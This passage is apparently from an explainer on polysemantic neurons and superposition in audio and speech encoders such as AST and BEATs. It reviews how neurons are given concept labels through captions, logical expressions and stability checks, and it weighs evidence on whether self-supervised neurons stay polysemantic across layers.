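# Polysemantic Neurons and Superposition in Audio and Speech Encoders

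## Audio encoders, neurons and superposition

An audio encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can use to name the sounds in the recording or transcribe its speech. The encoder has a dozen or more layers, each with thousands of neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number, which is high for some sounds and low for others. To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers often play it a large collection of clips and note which ones produce a high output from a given neuron. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one concept. A concept here is a property of sound that people can name, such as "dog bark", "loud" or "nasal consonant". Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, such as a bark, a snare drum and the vowel in "see".

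Researchers disagree about how common this mixing is in audio encoders and what causes it. One view holds that neurons stay polysemantic at every layer in encoders trained without human labels. Another holds that many neurons are selective for a single property. A third holds that neurons are the wrong thing to examine, because the network stores what it has learned in directions that span many neurons. All three views concern one particular place inside a network, a few steps removed from the sound clip.

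### From a sound clip to a neuron

A digital recording is a waveform, commonly 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. Most encoders for general audio first convert it into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in each frequency band at each moment. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, or AST, is typical. In *AST*, Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) slide a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and measure the energy in 128 bands at each step, so ten seconds of sound become a grid 128 cells high and about 1,000 wide. They then cut the grid into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells. Each patch covers a narrow range of frequencies for about a sixth of a second, and a ten-second clip yields roughly 1,200 patches. A linear map turns the 256 numbers in each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.

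Speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT process the waveform directly instead of a spectrogram. A stack of learned filters turns the waveform into one vector for every 20-millisecond time step, called a frame.

The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 12 of them in the AST. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets every position draw on the others, so that the vector for the end of a bark can take in information about its start. The feed-forward block works on each position by itself. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning of Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2023) writes out the layer as follows, where LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector:

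x̂ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x_out = x̂ + FF(LN(x̂))

Both parts add their output to the vector they receive. The 768 numbers at each position are therefore a running total kept from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

The neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the standard block computes

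FF(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, the function σ acts on each resulting number separately, and W₂ returns the vector to its original length. For the AST, *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) gives an inner width of 3,072, four times the outer width, and GELU as σ. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

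A neuron is one of those 3,072 inner numbers. To compute it, the network multiplies the 768 incoming numbers by the neuron's own 768 weights, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies GELU. The result is the neuron's activation at that position. The network then multiplies the activation by another 768 weights, from W₂, and adds the products to the residual stream. With 12 layers, an encoder of this size has 36,864 neurons, and a ten-second clip produces about 44 million activations.

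### What the encoders learned from

Encoders with nearly the same layers can have very different neurons because they were trained on different objectives. The AST is a supervised model, trained to predict labels that people had assigned. Its main training data was AudioSet, over two million ten-second YouTube clips with labels from a list of 527 sounds. Gong and colleagues started with the weights of an image classifier and then continued training on spectrograms. On the full AudioSet, starting from those weights raised mean average precision, a score on which 1 is perfect, from 0.366 to 0.459. The AST's neurons therefore began as detectors of visual patterns, and some of the odd combinations they respond to may date from then.

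Self-supervised encoders learn without human labels, usually by predicting hidden parts of the sound. In *BEATs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) hid 75% of the patches and trained the model to predict which of 1,024 codes each hidden patch had been assigned. A separate program, the tokenizer, assigns the codes. In the first round, it projects each patch through random weights and matches it to the nearest of a set of random vectors. In later rounds, the researchers train a new tokenizer to capture what the previous round's encoder had learned. BEATs has the same 12 layers and 768 dimensions as the AST. The strongest version, BEATs-iter3+, takes its codes from a tokenizer whose teacher had already been trained on human labels, so not every BEATs encoder is free of human labels, which matters for any claim about self-supervised neurons.

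In *Masked Modeling Duo* (M2D), Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2022) give the visible patches to one network and the hidden patches to another, and train the first to predict the vectors that the second computes. The second network's weights follow those of the first as a moving average. *Masked Modeling Duo for Speech* (2023) gives 60% as an example of the share of patches to hide. Its training error is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the predicted vector and the target, so the error depends only on the vectors' directions.

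HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are self-supervised speech models. HuBERT predicts cluster labels for masked stretches of audio, and the clusters come from the model's own hidden states in the previous round of training. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the true code for a masked stretch from a set that includes false ones. OpenAI's Whisper is supervised with transcripts rather than sound labels. Its encoder learns to provide whatever helps the decoder write down the words, and this task doesn't directly reward telling a cello from a viola.

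### Why neurons have a special status

A vector of 768 numbers can be described in any coordinate system, and for the residual stream there is little reason to care about the one in which the computer stores it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. If any invertible matrix is applied to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that read them, the coordinates change but the model's behavior stays the same. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate number 5 of such a vector to mean anything in particular.

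A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns the original (1, −1). The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call a basis whose axes matter in this way a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its axes.

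It therefore makes sense to ask what each of the 3,072 inner neurons of a feed-forward block responds to, but it is doubtful that the same question makes sense for the 768 numbers that leave the layer. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align what the model represents with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not people have a name for it. It could be something like "energy that rises for 50 milliseconds in two bands an octave apart". Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define and provisionally settled on properties that would each have their own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

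Researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If features 1, 2, … have directions w₁, w₂, … and strengths f₁, f₂, …, the layer's activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and projecting this vector onto a feature's direction gives that feature's strength. A monosemantic neuron is the simple case in which one feature's direction lies along the neuron's axis and no other feature's direction has a component along that axis.

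A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than this by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is present, the readings for others shift a little. This interference is smaller in large spaces. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so the space can fit a great many directions with little interference between any two.

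Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network arranged their directions in a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If we name the five directions after sounds and give each a length of 1, their coordinates are as follows.

| Feature | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
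|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Siren | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Cello | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Rain | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Door slam | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If we treat the first coordinate as a neuron that fires when its value is positive, it fires for three of the five sounds: the bark, the siren and the door slam. A researcher who tested it with audio clips would call it polysemantic and might look in vain for what the three sounds have in common, because they share only their place in the pentagon.

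The information is still there. When a bark plays alone, projecting the result onto all five directions gives 1 for the bark, 0.31 for its neighbours siren and door slam, and −0.81 for the other two. A ReLU at the output sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit for the sum of squared overlaps. For five arrows of length 1 in a plane, that limit is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly, so no other arrangement has less total overlap.

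The network makes errors when sounds coincide. When bark and siren occur together, both read 1.31 and everything else is negative, so the network overstates the two sounds but identifies them correctly. When bark and cello occur together, each reads only 0.19, while the siren, which is not in the clip, reads 0.62. Whether such errors matter depends on how often they occur. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, they coincide in 81% of inputs. Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. The toy networks don't use it without sparsity. When trained on features that are always active and differ in importance, they keep the two most important at right angles and drop the other three.

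How close two features' directions are also depends on how often the features occur together. In the toy networks, features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room and similar directions if there is not. Training gives features that never occur together opposing directions, often exactly opposite ones. If two features always occur together and there is little room, the network may store only their sum.

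Unlike the hidden units of a feed-forward block, the pentagon's two coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own (the ReLU comes later, at the output), so strictly they are not neurons, and the pentagon could sit at any angle. A ReLU on both coordinates would erase rain, which is negative on each. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of toy network with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. As the features became sparser, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic, and at some levels of sparsity one network contained both kinds. This version is a weaker guide than it looks, because the hidden ReLU does not help with the task and training tends to produce solutions that bypass it.

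All of this is about small networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. One line of work starts from the hypothesis and tries to find the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

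### Why sound is a hard case

Simultaneous sounds add together, whereas in a photograph the nearer object usually hides the one behind it. If the sounds share a frequency range, they occupy the same part of the spectrogram. For this reason, AudioSet clips can have several labels, and a neuron that is active on a clip labeled "speech", "dog" and "music" may be responding to any of them. The ESC-50 collection avoids this problem with 2,000 five-second recordings that each have one label out of 50, but these are much cleaner than most of what a microphone picks up. Overlap also matters for the theory, because superposition causes little interference only when features are rarely active at the same time.

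A single sound has several properties, such as its source, pitch, loudness and the acoustics of the room. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends on which concepts the researcher uses to describe sounds. A neuron that responds to barks, handclaps and slamming doors is polysemantic if sounds are labeled by source, but it may be a clean detector of sudden onsets. Loudness and room acoustics are also present in nearly every recording, so they are not sparse. Results from the toy networks suggest that such features would get their own dimensions if they matter enough to the task, while rare sources would share dimensions.

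An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much the room alone can change the input. They took ten ESC-50 recordings with different labels, added various reverberations and background noises, and plotted the spectrogram features and the BEATs tokenizer's codes in two dimensions. In the spectrogram plot, versions of one recording could lie far apart and recordings of different things close together. In the plot of the codes, versions of one recording clustered. This is weak evidence, because it comes from ten clips and a two-dimensional plot, and the plot shows the training targets, not the encoder's neurons. But it fits the idea that an encoder trained on such targets benefits less from representing the room than one trained to reconstruct the spectrogram.

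AudioSet has 527 classes and a feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons, enough for five per class. If these layers are in superposition, they must represent far more than the AudioSet classes, including speakers, speech sounds, pitches, rooms, textures, and properties that have no name.

A neuron has a separate activation for every frame of a clip, or for every patch in a patch-based encoder, while AudioSet's labels apply to the whole clip and do not mark when a sound occurs. A bark that lasts a fifth of a second in a ten-second recording can drive a neuron to its highest value and still leave its average over the clip close to zero. Whether a researcher counts that neuron as responding to barks therefore depends on whether they use its maximum or its average activation.

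## How a neuron is given a concept label

Once researchers have recorded a neuron's activations, they still have to turn them into a label such as "dog bark". This takes four decisions. They choose a probing set (the collection of clips that they play to the network), a way to reduce a neuron's many values over a clip to one number, a vocabulary of concepts that can serve as labels, and a rule that scores how well a concept matches the neuron. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine the four in one formula:

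label = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c; D)

Here D is the probing set, f gives a single number for the neuron on each clip, C is the vocabulary, c gives the probability that a clip contains the concept, and sim is the scoring rule. Yan and colleagues studied image networks, but the formula also works for sound. It always returns a label, even when every concept in the vocabulary fits the neuron badly.

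### Four decisions behind a label

The probing set limits what a researcher can find. ESC-50 has no class for speech or music, so a neuron that responds to barks and to the vowel in "see" may look like a pure bark detector when tested on it. The number of clips matters too. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between a score measured on a probing set and the score that unlimited data would give. One common score is AUROC, the probability that a neuron is more active on a random clip with the concept than on a random clip without it. For AUROC the limit is

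√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1−ρ)n) )

where n is the number of clips, ρ is the share of clips that contain the concept, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. A researcher who compares several concepts has to divide δ by their number. For ESC-50, with 2,000 clips, 50 equally common classes and δ at 5%, the limit comes to 0.31, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a worst case and typical errors are smaller. But each class has only 40 clips, so a label rests on less evidence than the size of the whole collection suggests.

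Reducing a neuron's outputs over a clip to one number is called pooling, and the choice between maximum and average can change which clips rank highest. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 during a 0.2-second bark and 0 for the rest of a five-second clip, but a steady 1 throughout a five-second clip of a vacuum cleaner. The bark clip ranks higher by maximum (8 versus 1), while the vacuum cleaner clip ranks higher by average (1 versus 0.32).

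A label vocabulary can be closed (a fixed list) or open (a language model writes the label freely). If the list contains only sound sources, a neuron that detects sudden onsets will still get the name of a source, perhaps "door knock". An open vocabulary avoids this problem but makes it harder to tell whether two labels mean the same thing.

The matching rule is easy to get wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron in an image network that is active only on pets. They show it two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and score four possible labels:

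| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of the activating images that show the concept. Precision is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. If a neuron activates on exactly the images that show pets, the label "pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too general, and the same precision as "dog", which is too narrow.

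Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring rules on image and language models. They took the correct concept, removed half of its labels or added surplus ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five rules passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy did not pass both, although it needed the least data to stabilize in simulations by Yan and colleagues. Accuracy is misleading because a neuron that is active on 5% of clips scores 95% for a concept that never occurs.

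### Labels from captions

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) present Audio Network Dissection (*AND*), which they describe as the first framework for explaining the neurons of audio networks in natural language. They applied it to the AST and two versions of BEATs, using ESC-50 as the probing set. For one version of BEATs, they fine-tuned the whole network to classify sounds; for the other, they trained only a final linear layer, so the encoder's neurons were unchanged from pre-training. The open-vocabulary procedure has five steps.

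1. SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio as input, writes a caption for every clip.
2. A program ranks the clips by the neuron's activation and selects the five highest and the five lowest.
3. Llama-2-chat-13B, a text-only language model, summarises the captions of the five highest clips and, separately, those of the five lowest.
4. The program compares the two summaries with a text-similarity score, using a cut-off of 0.7, and deletes from the high summary whatever also appears in the low one.
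5. A part-of-speech tagger extracts adjectives and other terms from the remaining text, and a filter removes words that do not describe sound.

Step 4, which Wu and colleagues call calibration, is meant to remove remarks that would fit almost any clip. For one AST neuron, both summaries mentioned "no background noise", which is true of much of ESC-50, so the program deleted it. The contrast with the low group is weak if the ranking uses activations after GELU, because GELU turns every negative input into a value between about −0.17 and 0, and tiny differences can then decide which five clips come last. Step 4 also deletes a property that excites the neuron if that property appears in the low group. *AND* does not specify how the values within a clip are combined into one number.

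The closed-vocabulary match instead follows *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for image networks that scores each image against each concept and averages a neuron's activation over the image. For sound, a text encoder turns each clip's caption and each concept name into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors measures their similarity. ESC-50 has 2,000 clips and 50 class names, so the result is a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns, in which the "dog" column records how similar each caption is to "dog". The neuron's activations, one per clip, form another column. The neuron's label is the concept whose column is most similar to this one.

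Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives to this caption match. One uses CLAP, a model that encodes both sounds and text, to compare the concept names with the recordings directly. The other gives Llama the captions of the top clips and asks it to choose a concept from the list.

One AST neuron described in *AND* received the labels "steam rushing" and "bell-ringers crucifying", which fit its sounds poorly. Its five top clips are church bells, a clock alarm, clapping, a creaking door and more clapping. "Bell-ringers" fits the church bells and perhaps the alarm, "steam rushing" is at best a loose description of applause, and "crucifying" doesn't describe a sound. The summary of the clips also includes a frog, though none of the clips is a recording of one. A creaking door and a croaking frog both produce a rapid series of clicks, so SALMONN may have misidentified the door, or Llama may have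 added the frog.

Bells, alarms, claps and creaks are all repeated sounds with sharp onsets, so this neuron may be responding to that one pattern, which neither label mentions. It looks polysemantic when judged by class names.

### How accurate the caption-based labels are

Each neuron in the output layer stands for a class, so its correct label is already known. Wu and colleagues ran the closed-vocabulary match on these neurons and counted how often it returned the right class name.

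| Network | Correct with captions | Correct with CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 100% | 96% |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | 76% | 74% |
| BEATs, frozen encoder | 58% | 46% |

With one neuron per class, each neuron accounts for two percentage points, and captions beat CLAP by two, one and six neurons. Each figure is also the best of five similarity functions, so the results look somewhat better than they would with a function fixed in advance. The lower scores for BEATs may come partly from the classifier rather than from labelling errors. If the classifier recognises a class poorly, the output neuron for that class may respond to something else.

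The perfect score on the AST shows that SALMONN's captions carry enough information to separate 50 kinds of sound. It is weaker evidence about the labels given to hidden neurons. The closed-vocabulary match uses all 2,000 clips, so random captioning errors partly cancel out, and the correct label is always among the options. The open-vocabulary labels for hidden neurons depend on summaries of five captions, and the output-layer test does not use those summaries.

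Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so people have to check the descriptions by listening to the clips. In *AND*, the authors did this themselves after a trial with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk failed. They scored descriptions of 120 AST neurons, about 0.3% of the total, from 1 to 5 on whether they fit most of the top clips. The summaries from step 4 averaged 3.49, and two other kinds of description averaged 3.24 and 2.73. The raters also wrote their own descriptions of the clips, and the step 4 summaries matched these most closely.

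The score of 3.49 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and the raters knew the method and had an interest in its success. The rating question also measures only recall, so a description that is too general can score well. For example, "a short, clear sound" would describe most of the top clips of many neurons. The raters judged each description on the same kind of highly activating clips that had produced it, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating on separate data.

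A method for image networks includes a check that the audio pipeline lacks. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) also caption the top images and summarise the captions, but they treat the resulting labels as candidates. They generate ten new images for each of five candidates, show these to the network and prefer the label whose images activate the neuron most. An audio version could generate the sound of rushing steam and test whether the neuron responds. If the generated sounds were realistic, this would catch a label such as "steam rushing" that came from a captioning error.

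### Errors that come from the captioner

SALMONN's mistakes can make a neuron seem to respond to more or fewer concepts than it does. If SALMONN describes some barks as coughs and others as knocks, a neuron that responds only to barks will appear to respond to three things. A neuron with three unrelated triggers will appear to have one if SALMONN describes a bark, a snare drum and a slammed door all as "a loud, short sound". A property missing from SALMONN's descriptions, such as the length of an echo, cannot become a label, so the top clips of a neuron that detects it will seem to have nothing in common.

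Because each summary uses only five clips, even a modest caption error rate affects many summaries. If errors are independent, all five captions are right for 59% of neurons when captions are 90% accurate, and for 33% when they are 80% accurate. Calibration does not help much, because it removes a mistake only if the same mistake appears in the summary of the lowest-activating clips.

Researchers can verify some labels without the captioner. *AND* compares the labels "loud" and "high-pitched" with loudness and pitch measured from the waveforms. Labels such as "rustling" have no equally simple measurement. CLAP avoids captions but has its own errors, and it did worse on all three networks.

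### Logical expressions in place of captions

In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) build their vocabulary from acoustic measurements. They cut music into three-second clips, compute 57 acoustic features for each, and tag a clip if a feature falls in the lowest or highest quarter of the training data. A clip with a high spectral centroid, meaning its energy sits at high frequencies, gets the tag "Bright", and one with a low centroid gets "Dark". A clip whose energy is spread widely across frequencies gets "Rich", and one with a narrow spread gets "Pure".

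For each neuron, Das and Hitzler collect one group of clips that activate it to at least 60% of its maximum and another that activate it to 20% or less, discarding the rest. A program called DL-Learner then searches for a combination of tags, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covers the first group and excludes the second. One neuron in a genre classifier was labeled "Bright and (not (Rich))".

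Das and Hitzler then tested the expression on new music. They ran ten clips that satisfied it and ten that did not through the network, and counted how many in each group pushed the neuron above the 60% mark. For "Bright and (not (Rich))", six matching clips and one non-matching clip did. They counted an expression as confirmed if at least half of the matching clips triggered the neuron. They confirmed expressions for 9 of 32 neurons in the genre classifier and 10 of 32 in an instrument classifier. On further clips, 7 of the 9 neurons and 9 of the 10 were significantly more active when the expression was true.

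Ten clips per group is very few. The neuron labeled "Crisp and Smooth" activated on seven of ten matching clips and one of ten others, which looks better than the result for "Bright and (not (Rich))", but in the later test the difference was far from significant (p = 0.56).

The trigger rate is also a measure of precision, so it shows whether bright sounds activate the neuron but not whether other sounds account for most of its activity. Suppose that ten out of 100 clips satisfy the expression. If six of those ten trigger the neuron, and nine of the other 90 (one in ten) also trigger it, then 60% of the neuron's strong responses come from clips that its label doesn't describe.

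This method avoids captioning errors, and anyone can recompute a tag from the recording. But its vocabulary doesn't include sound sources, so a neuron that responds to cellos can only get some mixture of "Dark", "Smooth" and "Melodic". One reason to expect good matches in this study is that the classifiers are small networks that take the 57 features as input, and the tags are made by applying thresholds to the same kind of features. This reason would not apply to the AST or BEATs. Das and Hitzler examined only the last hidden layer, and they acknowledge that the thresholds are heuristic and that the tags are only proxies for what listeners perceive.

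### Testing whether a label is stable

*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) tests whether a unit gets the same label when the labelling is repeated with different clips. The test uses Qwen3-TTS, a system that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. This system generates speech rather than encoding it, and the labelled units are sparse features, which are directions learned by a small auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder), rather than neurons. The test would work just as well on neurons.

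They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that accepts audio, five clips that activated a feature and five that did not, and asked what distinguished them. One label it produced was "Whispered or highly breathy, hushed speech". Diwan and colleagues then ran three checks:

- Coherence: Gemini hears ten activating clips and one other, and has to find the odd one out. It must succeed in at least three of five attempts, where guessing would succeed one time in 11.
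- Label fit: Gemini sorts 20 new clips, half of them activating, by whether they match the label. It must get at least 75% right.
- Label stability: Gemini writes the label again, once from the original clips and once from new ones, and then compares each new label with the old one. A match scores 1, a partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0, and the average must be at least 0.5.

Of 500 sparse features, 92 passed all three checks. As a control, Diwan and colleagues put 500 random directions through the same procedure, and 17 passed. Average label fit barely differed, at 63% for sparse features and 60% for random directions. Coherence differed more, at 43% against 25%. A plausible label that predicts new clips slightly better than chance is weak evidence that a unit means anything, since Gemini can find such a label for a random direction too.

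The labels also depended on the choice of clips, even among features that passed. When Diwan and colleagues extended the search to the rest of the layer, they had 684 such features. Their labels scored 0.85 for stability when Gemini was given the original clips again, but 0.66 when it was given new ones. A label from Audio Network Dissection is also based on five clips, and a rerun with the next five would be an easy way to test whether the label changes.

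Gemini both writes and judges the labels, so if it consistently mislabels one property as another, the wrong label can pass every check. To guard against this, Diwan and colleagues asked paid listeners to match labels to clips for 50 features that had passed and 50 that had failed. The listeners were right 64.4% of the time for the features that passed and 51.0% for those that failed, where guessing gives 50%. The checks therefore select better labels, but listeners still matched those labels wrongly more than a third of the time.

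A feature that fails the checks may still be meaningful, because Gemini may recognize and describe some properties better than others. Voices seem to be among the properties it handles well. Features whose activating clips came from a few groups of similar voices made up 19.5% of those eligible for the test, but 63.7% of those that passed. A voice-cloning system may well devote much of its capacity to voices, but Diwan and colleagues note that Gemini's abilities as the judge could produce the same pattern.

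Yan and colleagues test whether a label is stable without using a second language model. They draw many random samples from the probing set, with replacement, and find the best label for each sample. If the label keeps changing, they report a set of possible concepts instead of one, designed to contain the right concept with a chosen probability. They tested this on image networks. For a neuron like the one with the church bells, such a set might have been more informative than "steam rushing".

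### Neurons that respond to several things

A label that describes what the top clips have in common is a poor fit for a polysemantic neuron, because its triggers may have nothing in common. The top clips may also leave out some triggers. ESC-50 has 40 clips of each class, so a neuron that responds strongly to barks and a little less to sirens can have barks in all five top places and so look monosemantic. Logical expressions can in principle describe such a neuron, because they allow "or". One of the confirmed expressions from Das and Hitzler is "Crisp and ((Loud and Slow) or (not (Rich)))". These tags still cannot express "bark or siren", however.

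To estimate how many neurons have no single concept, Wu and colleagues grouped the captions by similarity and checked whether a neuron's top clips had a group in common, instead of using the finished labels. This avoids relying on Llama, but the result still depends on SALMONN's captions.

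## The view that self-supervised neurons stay polysemantic at every layer

The main evidence for this view comes from *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024), which also introduced caption-based labels for audio neurons. The study measured how polysemantic neurons are at each layer of three encoders. Neurons became more focused from the first layers to the last in the encoder trained on human labels throughout, but not in the encoder whose neurons were trained only by masked prediction. Wu and colleagues concluded that self-supervised learning "encourages neurons to be polysemantic for exploring high-level features".

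If this view is right, the last layers of a supervised encoder are the best place to start looking for neurons with a clear meaning, while no layer of a self-supervised encoder would be better than any other.

### Three encoders with different exposure to labels

The three encoders are the AST and two versions of BEATs. Each has 12 transformer layers, which *AND* calls blocks. The encoders differ in how much human labels shaped the neurons in these layers.

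The AST was trained on labels at every stage, first to classify images and then to classify sound. BEATs was pretrained by masked prediction, and its neurons learned from labels only when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on ESC-50. In the frozen version, they used those labels to train only the final classification layer.

The two versions of BEATs give the cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture and the same kind of pre-training. A difference between their neurons therefore most likely comes from fine-tuning on labels. The AST and frozen BEATs show the larger contrast, but they differ in more ways. For example, the AST started from image weights, which might partly explain why its neurons change with depth.

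If Wu and colleagues used BEATs-iter3+, even their frozen encoder was not entirely free of human labels, which influenced that version indirectly through its tokenizer. But this influence should make frozen BEATs look more like the AST, so it can't easily explain why the two differ.

### Counting adjectives

One of the two measures in *AND* is the mean number of adjectives per neuron in each block. A program counts the adjectives in each neuron's caption-based description, so a neuron described as "loud" and "high-pitched" scores 2.

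The idea is that a neuron that responds to a narrower range of sounds can be described in fewer words. Adjectives are a reasonable choice because they name qualities of sound, and Wu and colleagues also found that these networks distinguish sounds by combining basic acoustic features rather than by using abstract concepts.

In the AST, the number of adjectives falls with depth. In frozen BEATs it stays roughly level, and fine-tuned BEATs lies between the two. This matches the claim that training on labels makes deeper neurons more selective.

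The average number of adjectives per neuron fits this view less well. Frozen BEATs has fewer than the other two networks, so if more adjectives meant more mixing, it would be the least polysemantic of the three. But a short description can also mean that a neuron's top clips had little in common to describe, which is one reason the argument relies on how the number changes with depth rather than on its overall level.

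### Counting neurons whose top clips have nothing in common

The other measure is closer to the usual meaning of "polysemantic". It uses captions to test whether the clips that activate a neuron most strongly have anything in common.

1. An algorithm called K-means sorts the caption sentences into 11 clusters of similar sentences. It represents each sentence as a vector and places 11 centres among the vectors. It then repeatedly assigns every sentence to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its sentences.
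2. A caption belongs to a cluster if at least one of its sentences does. A caption with several sentences can therefore belong to several clusters.
3. For each neuron, a program takes the captions of the five clips that activate it most and finds the cluster that contains the most of them.
4. If that cluster contains fewer than four of the five captions, the neuron counts as "uninterpretable".

In symbols, let m be the largest number of top-five captions that belong to any one cluster:

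m = max over k of (number of top-five captions with a sentence in cluster k)

A neuron is uninterpretable if m is 3 or less. Wu and colleagues measure polysemanticity by the percentage of such neurons in a block.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the captions for two neurons fall into clusters we can call "animal", "water", "alarm", "short", "repeated" and "outdoors".

| Top clip | Clusters for neuron A | Clusters for neuron B |
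|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animal, short | Animal, short |
| 2 | Animal, outdoors | Alarm, repeated |
| 3 | Animal, short | Animal, outdoors |
| 4 | Water, outdoors | Water, repeated |
| 5 | Animal, short | Animal, short |
| Largest shared cluster | Animal (4 clips) | Animal (3 clips) |
| Result | Interpretable | Uninterpretable |

Neuron A passes the test even though one of its top clips is about water. Three of neuron B's five clips are of animals, but it fails, just as a neuron with five unrelated clips would. The percentage for a block is therefore the share of neurons that fail the test, not the number of concepts a typical neuron responds to.

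Clusters can form around the qualities of sounds as well as their sources, so a detector of sudden onsets can pass the test if the captions of its top clips mention a short, sharp sound. This makes the test fairer than one based on class names.

The results by depth follow the same order as the adjective count:

| Encoder | When labels shaped its inner neurons | Adjectives per neuron, from first block to last | Uninterpretable neurons, from first block to last |
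|---|---|---|---|
| AST | At every stage | Falls | Falls |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | Only after pre-training | In between | In between |
| BEATs, frozen | Not directly | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |

Wu and colleagues present the counts as plotted curves, so the evidence is mainly the shapes of those curves. Chance variation among neurons is unlikely to explain the shapes, because a block has 3,072 neurons and, if they were independent, a figure of 50% would have a standard error of less than one percentage point. A more serious limit is that the study includes only one encoder of each kind, so the curves can't show how much another AST or another self-supervised encoder would differ.

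### Longer lists, other thresholds and music

A neuron's top five clips are only 0.25% of ESC-50, so they show a small part of what it responds to. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the cluster count with the top 10 and top 20 clips. They also tried several thresholds for how many clips must share a cluster. Neither change altered their conclusion.

The longer lists are a useful check because they can include weaker triggers that may not reach the top five. A neuron that truly detects one class can still fill all 20 places with that class, since ESC-50 has 40 clips of each.

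Changing the threshold mostly shifts the curves up or down. For a fixed number of clips, a stricter threshold can only raise the share of uninterpretable neurons. This measure therefore gives no single correct percentage of polysemantic neurons in an encoder. The claim about self-supervised encoders depends on comparing early and late blocks at the same threshold.

Wu and colleagues repeated the count on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 music clips in ten genres. With the threshold at four, at least 80% of neurons were interpretable, meaning that four of their top five clips had something in common.

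This rules out the view that most neurons are polysemantic whatever the input sounds, but it is compatible with the weaker view that mixing persists at every depth. The result may also reflect the music as much as the neurons, because captions of music clips are likely to resemble one another. If 80% of all captions in a collection contained a sentence from one cluster, five clips drawn at random would pass the test 74% of the time. If only 30% did, the chance of passing because of that cluster would be 3%. ESC-50 is a harder test because its sounds are more varied, ranging from crying babies to chainsaws.

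### Why labels could narrow deep neurons

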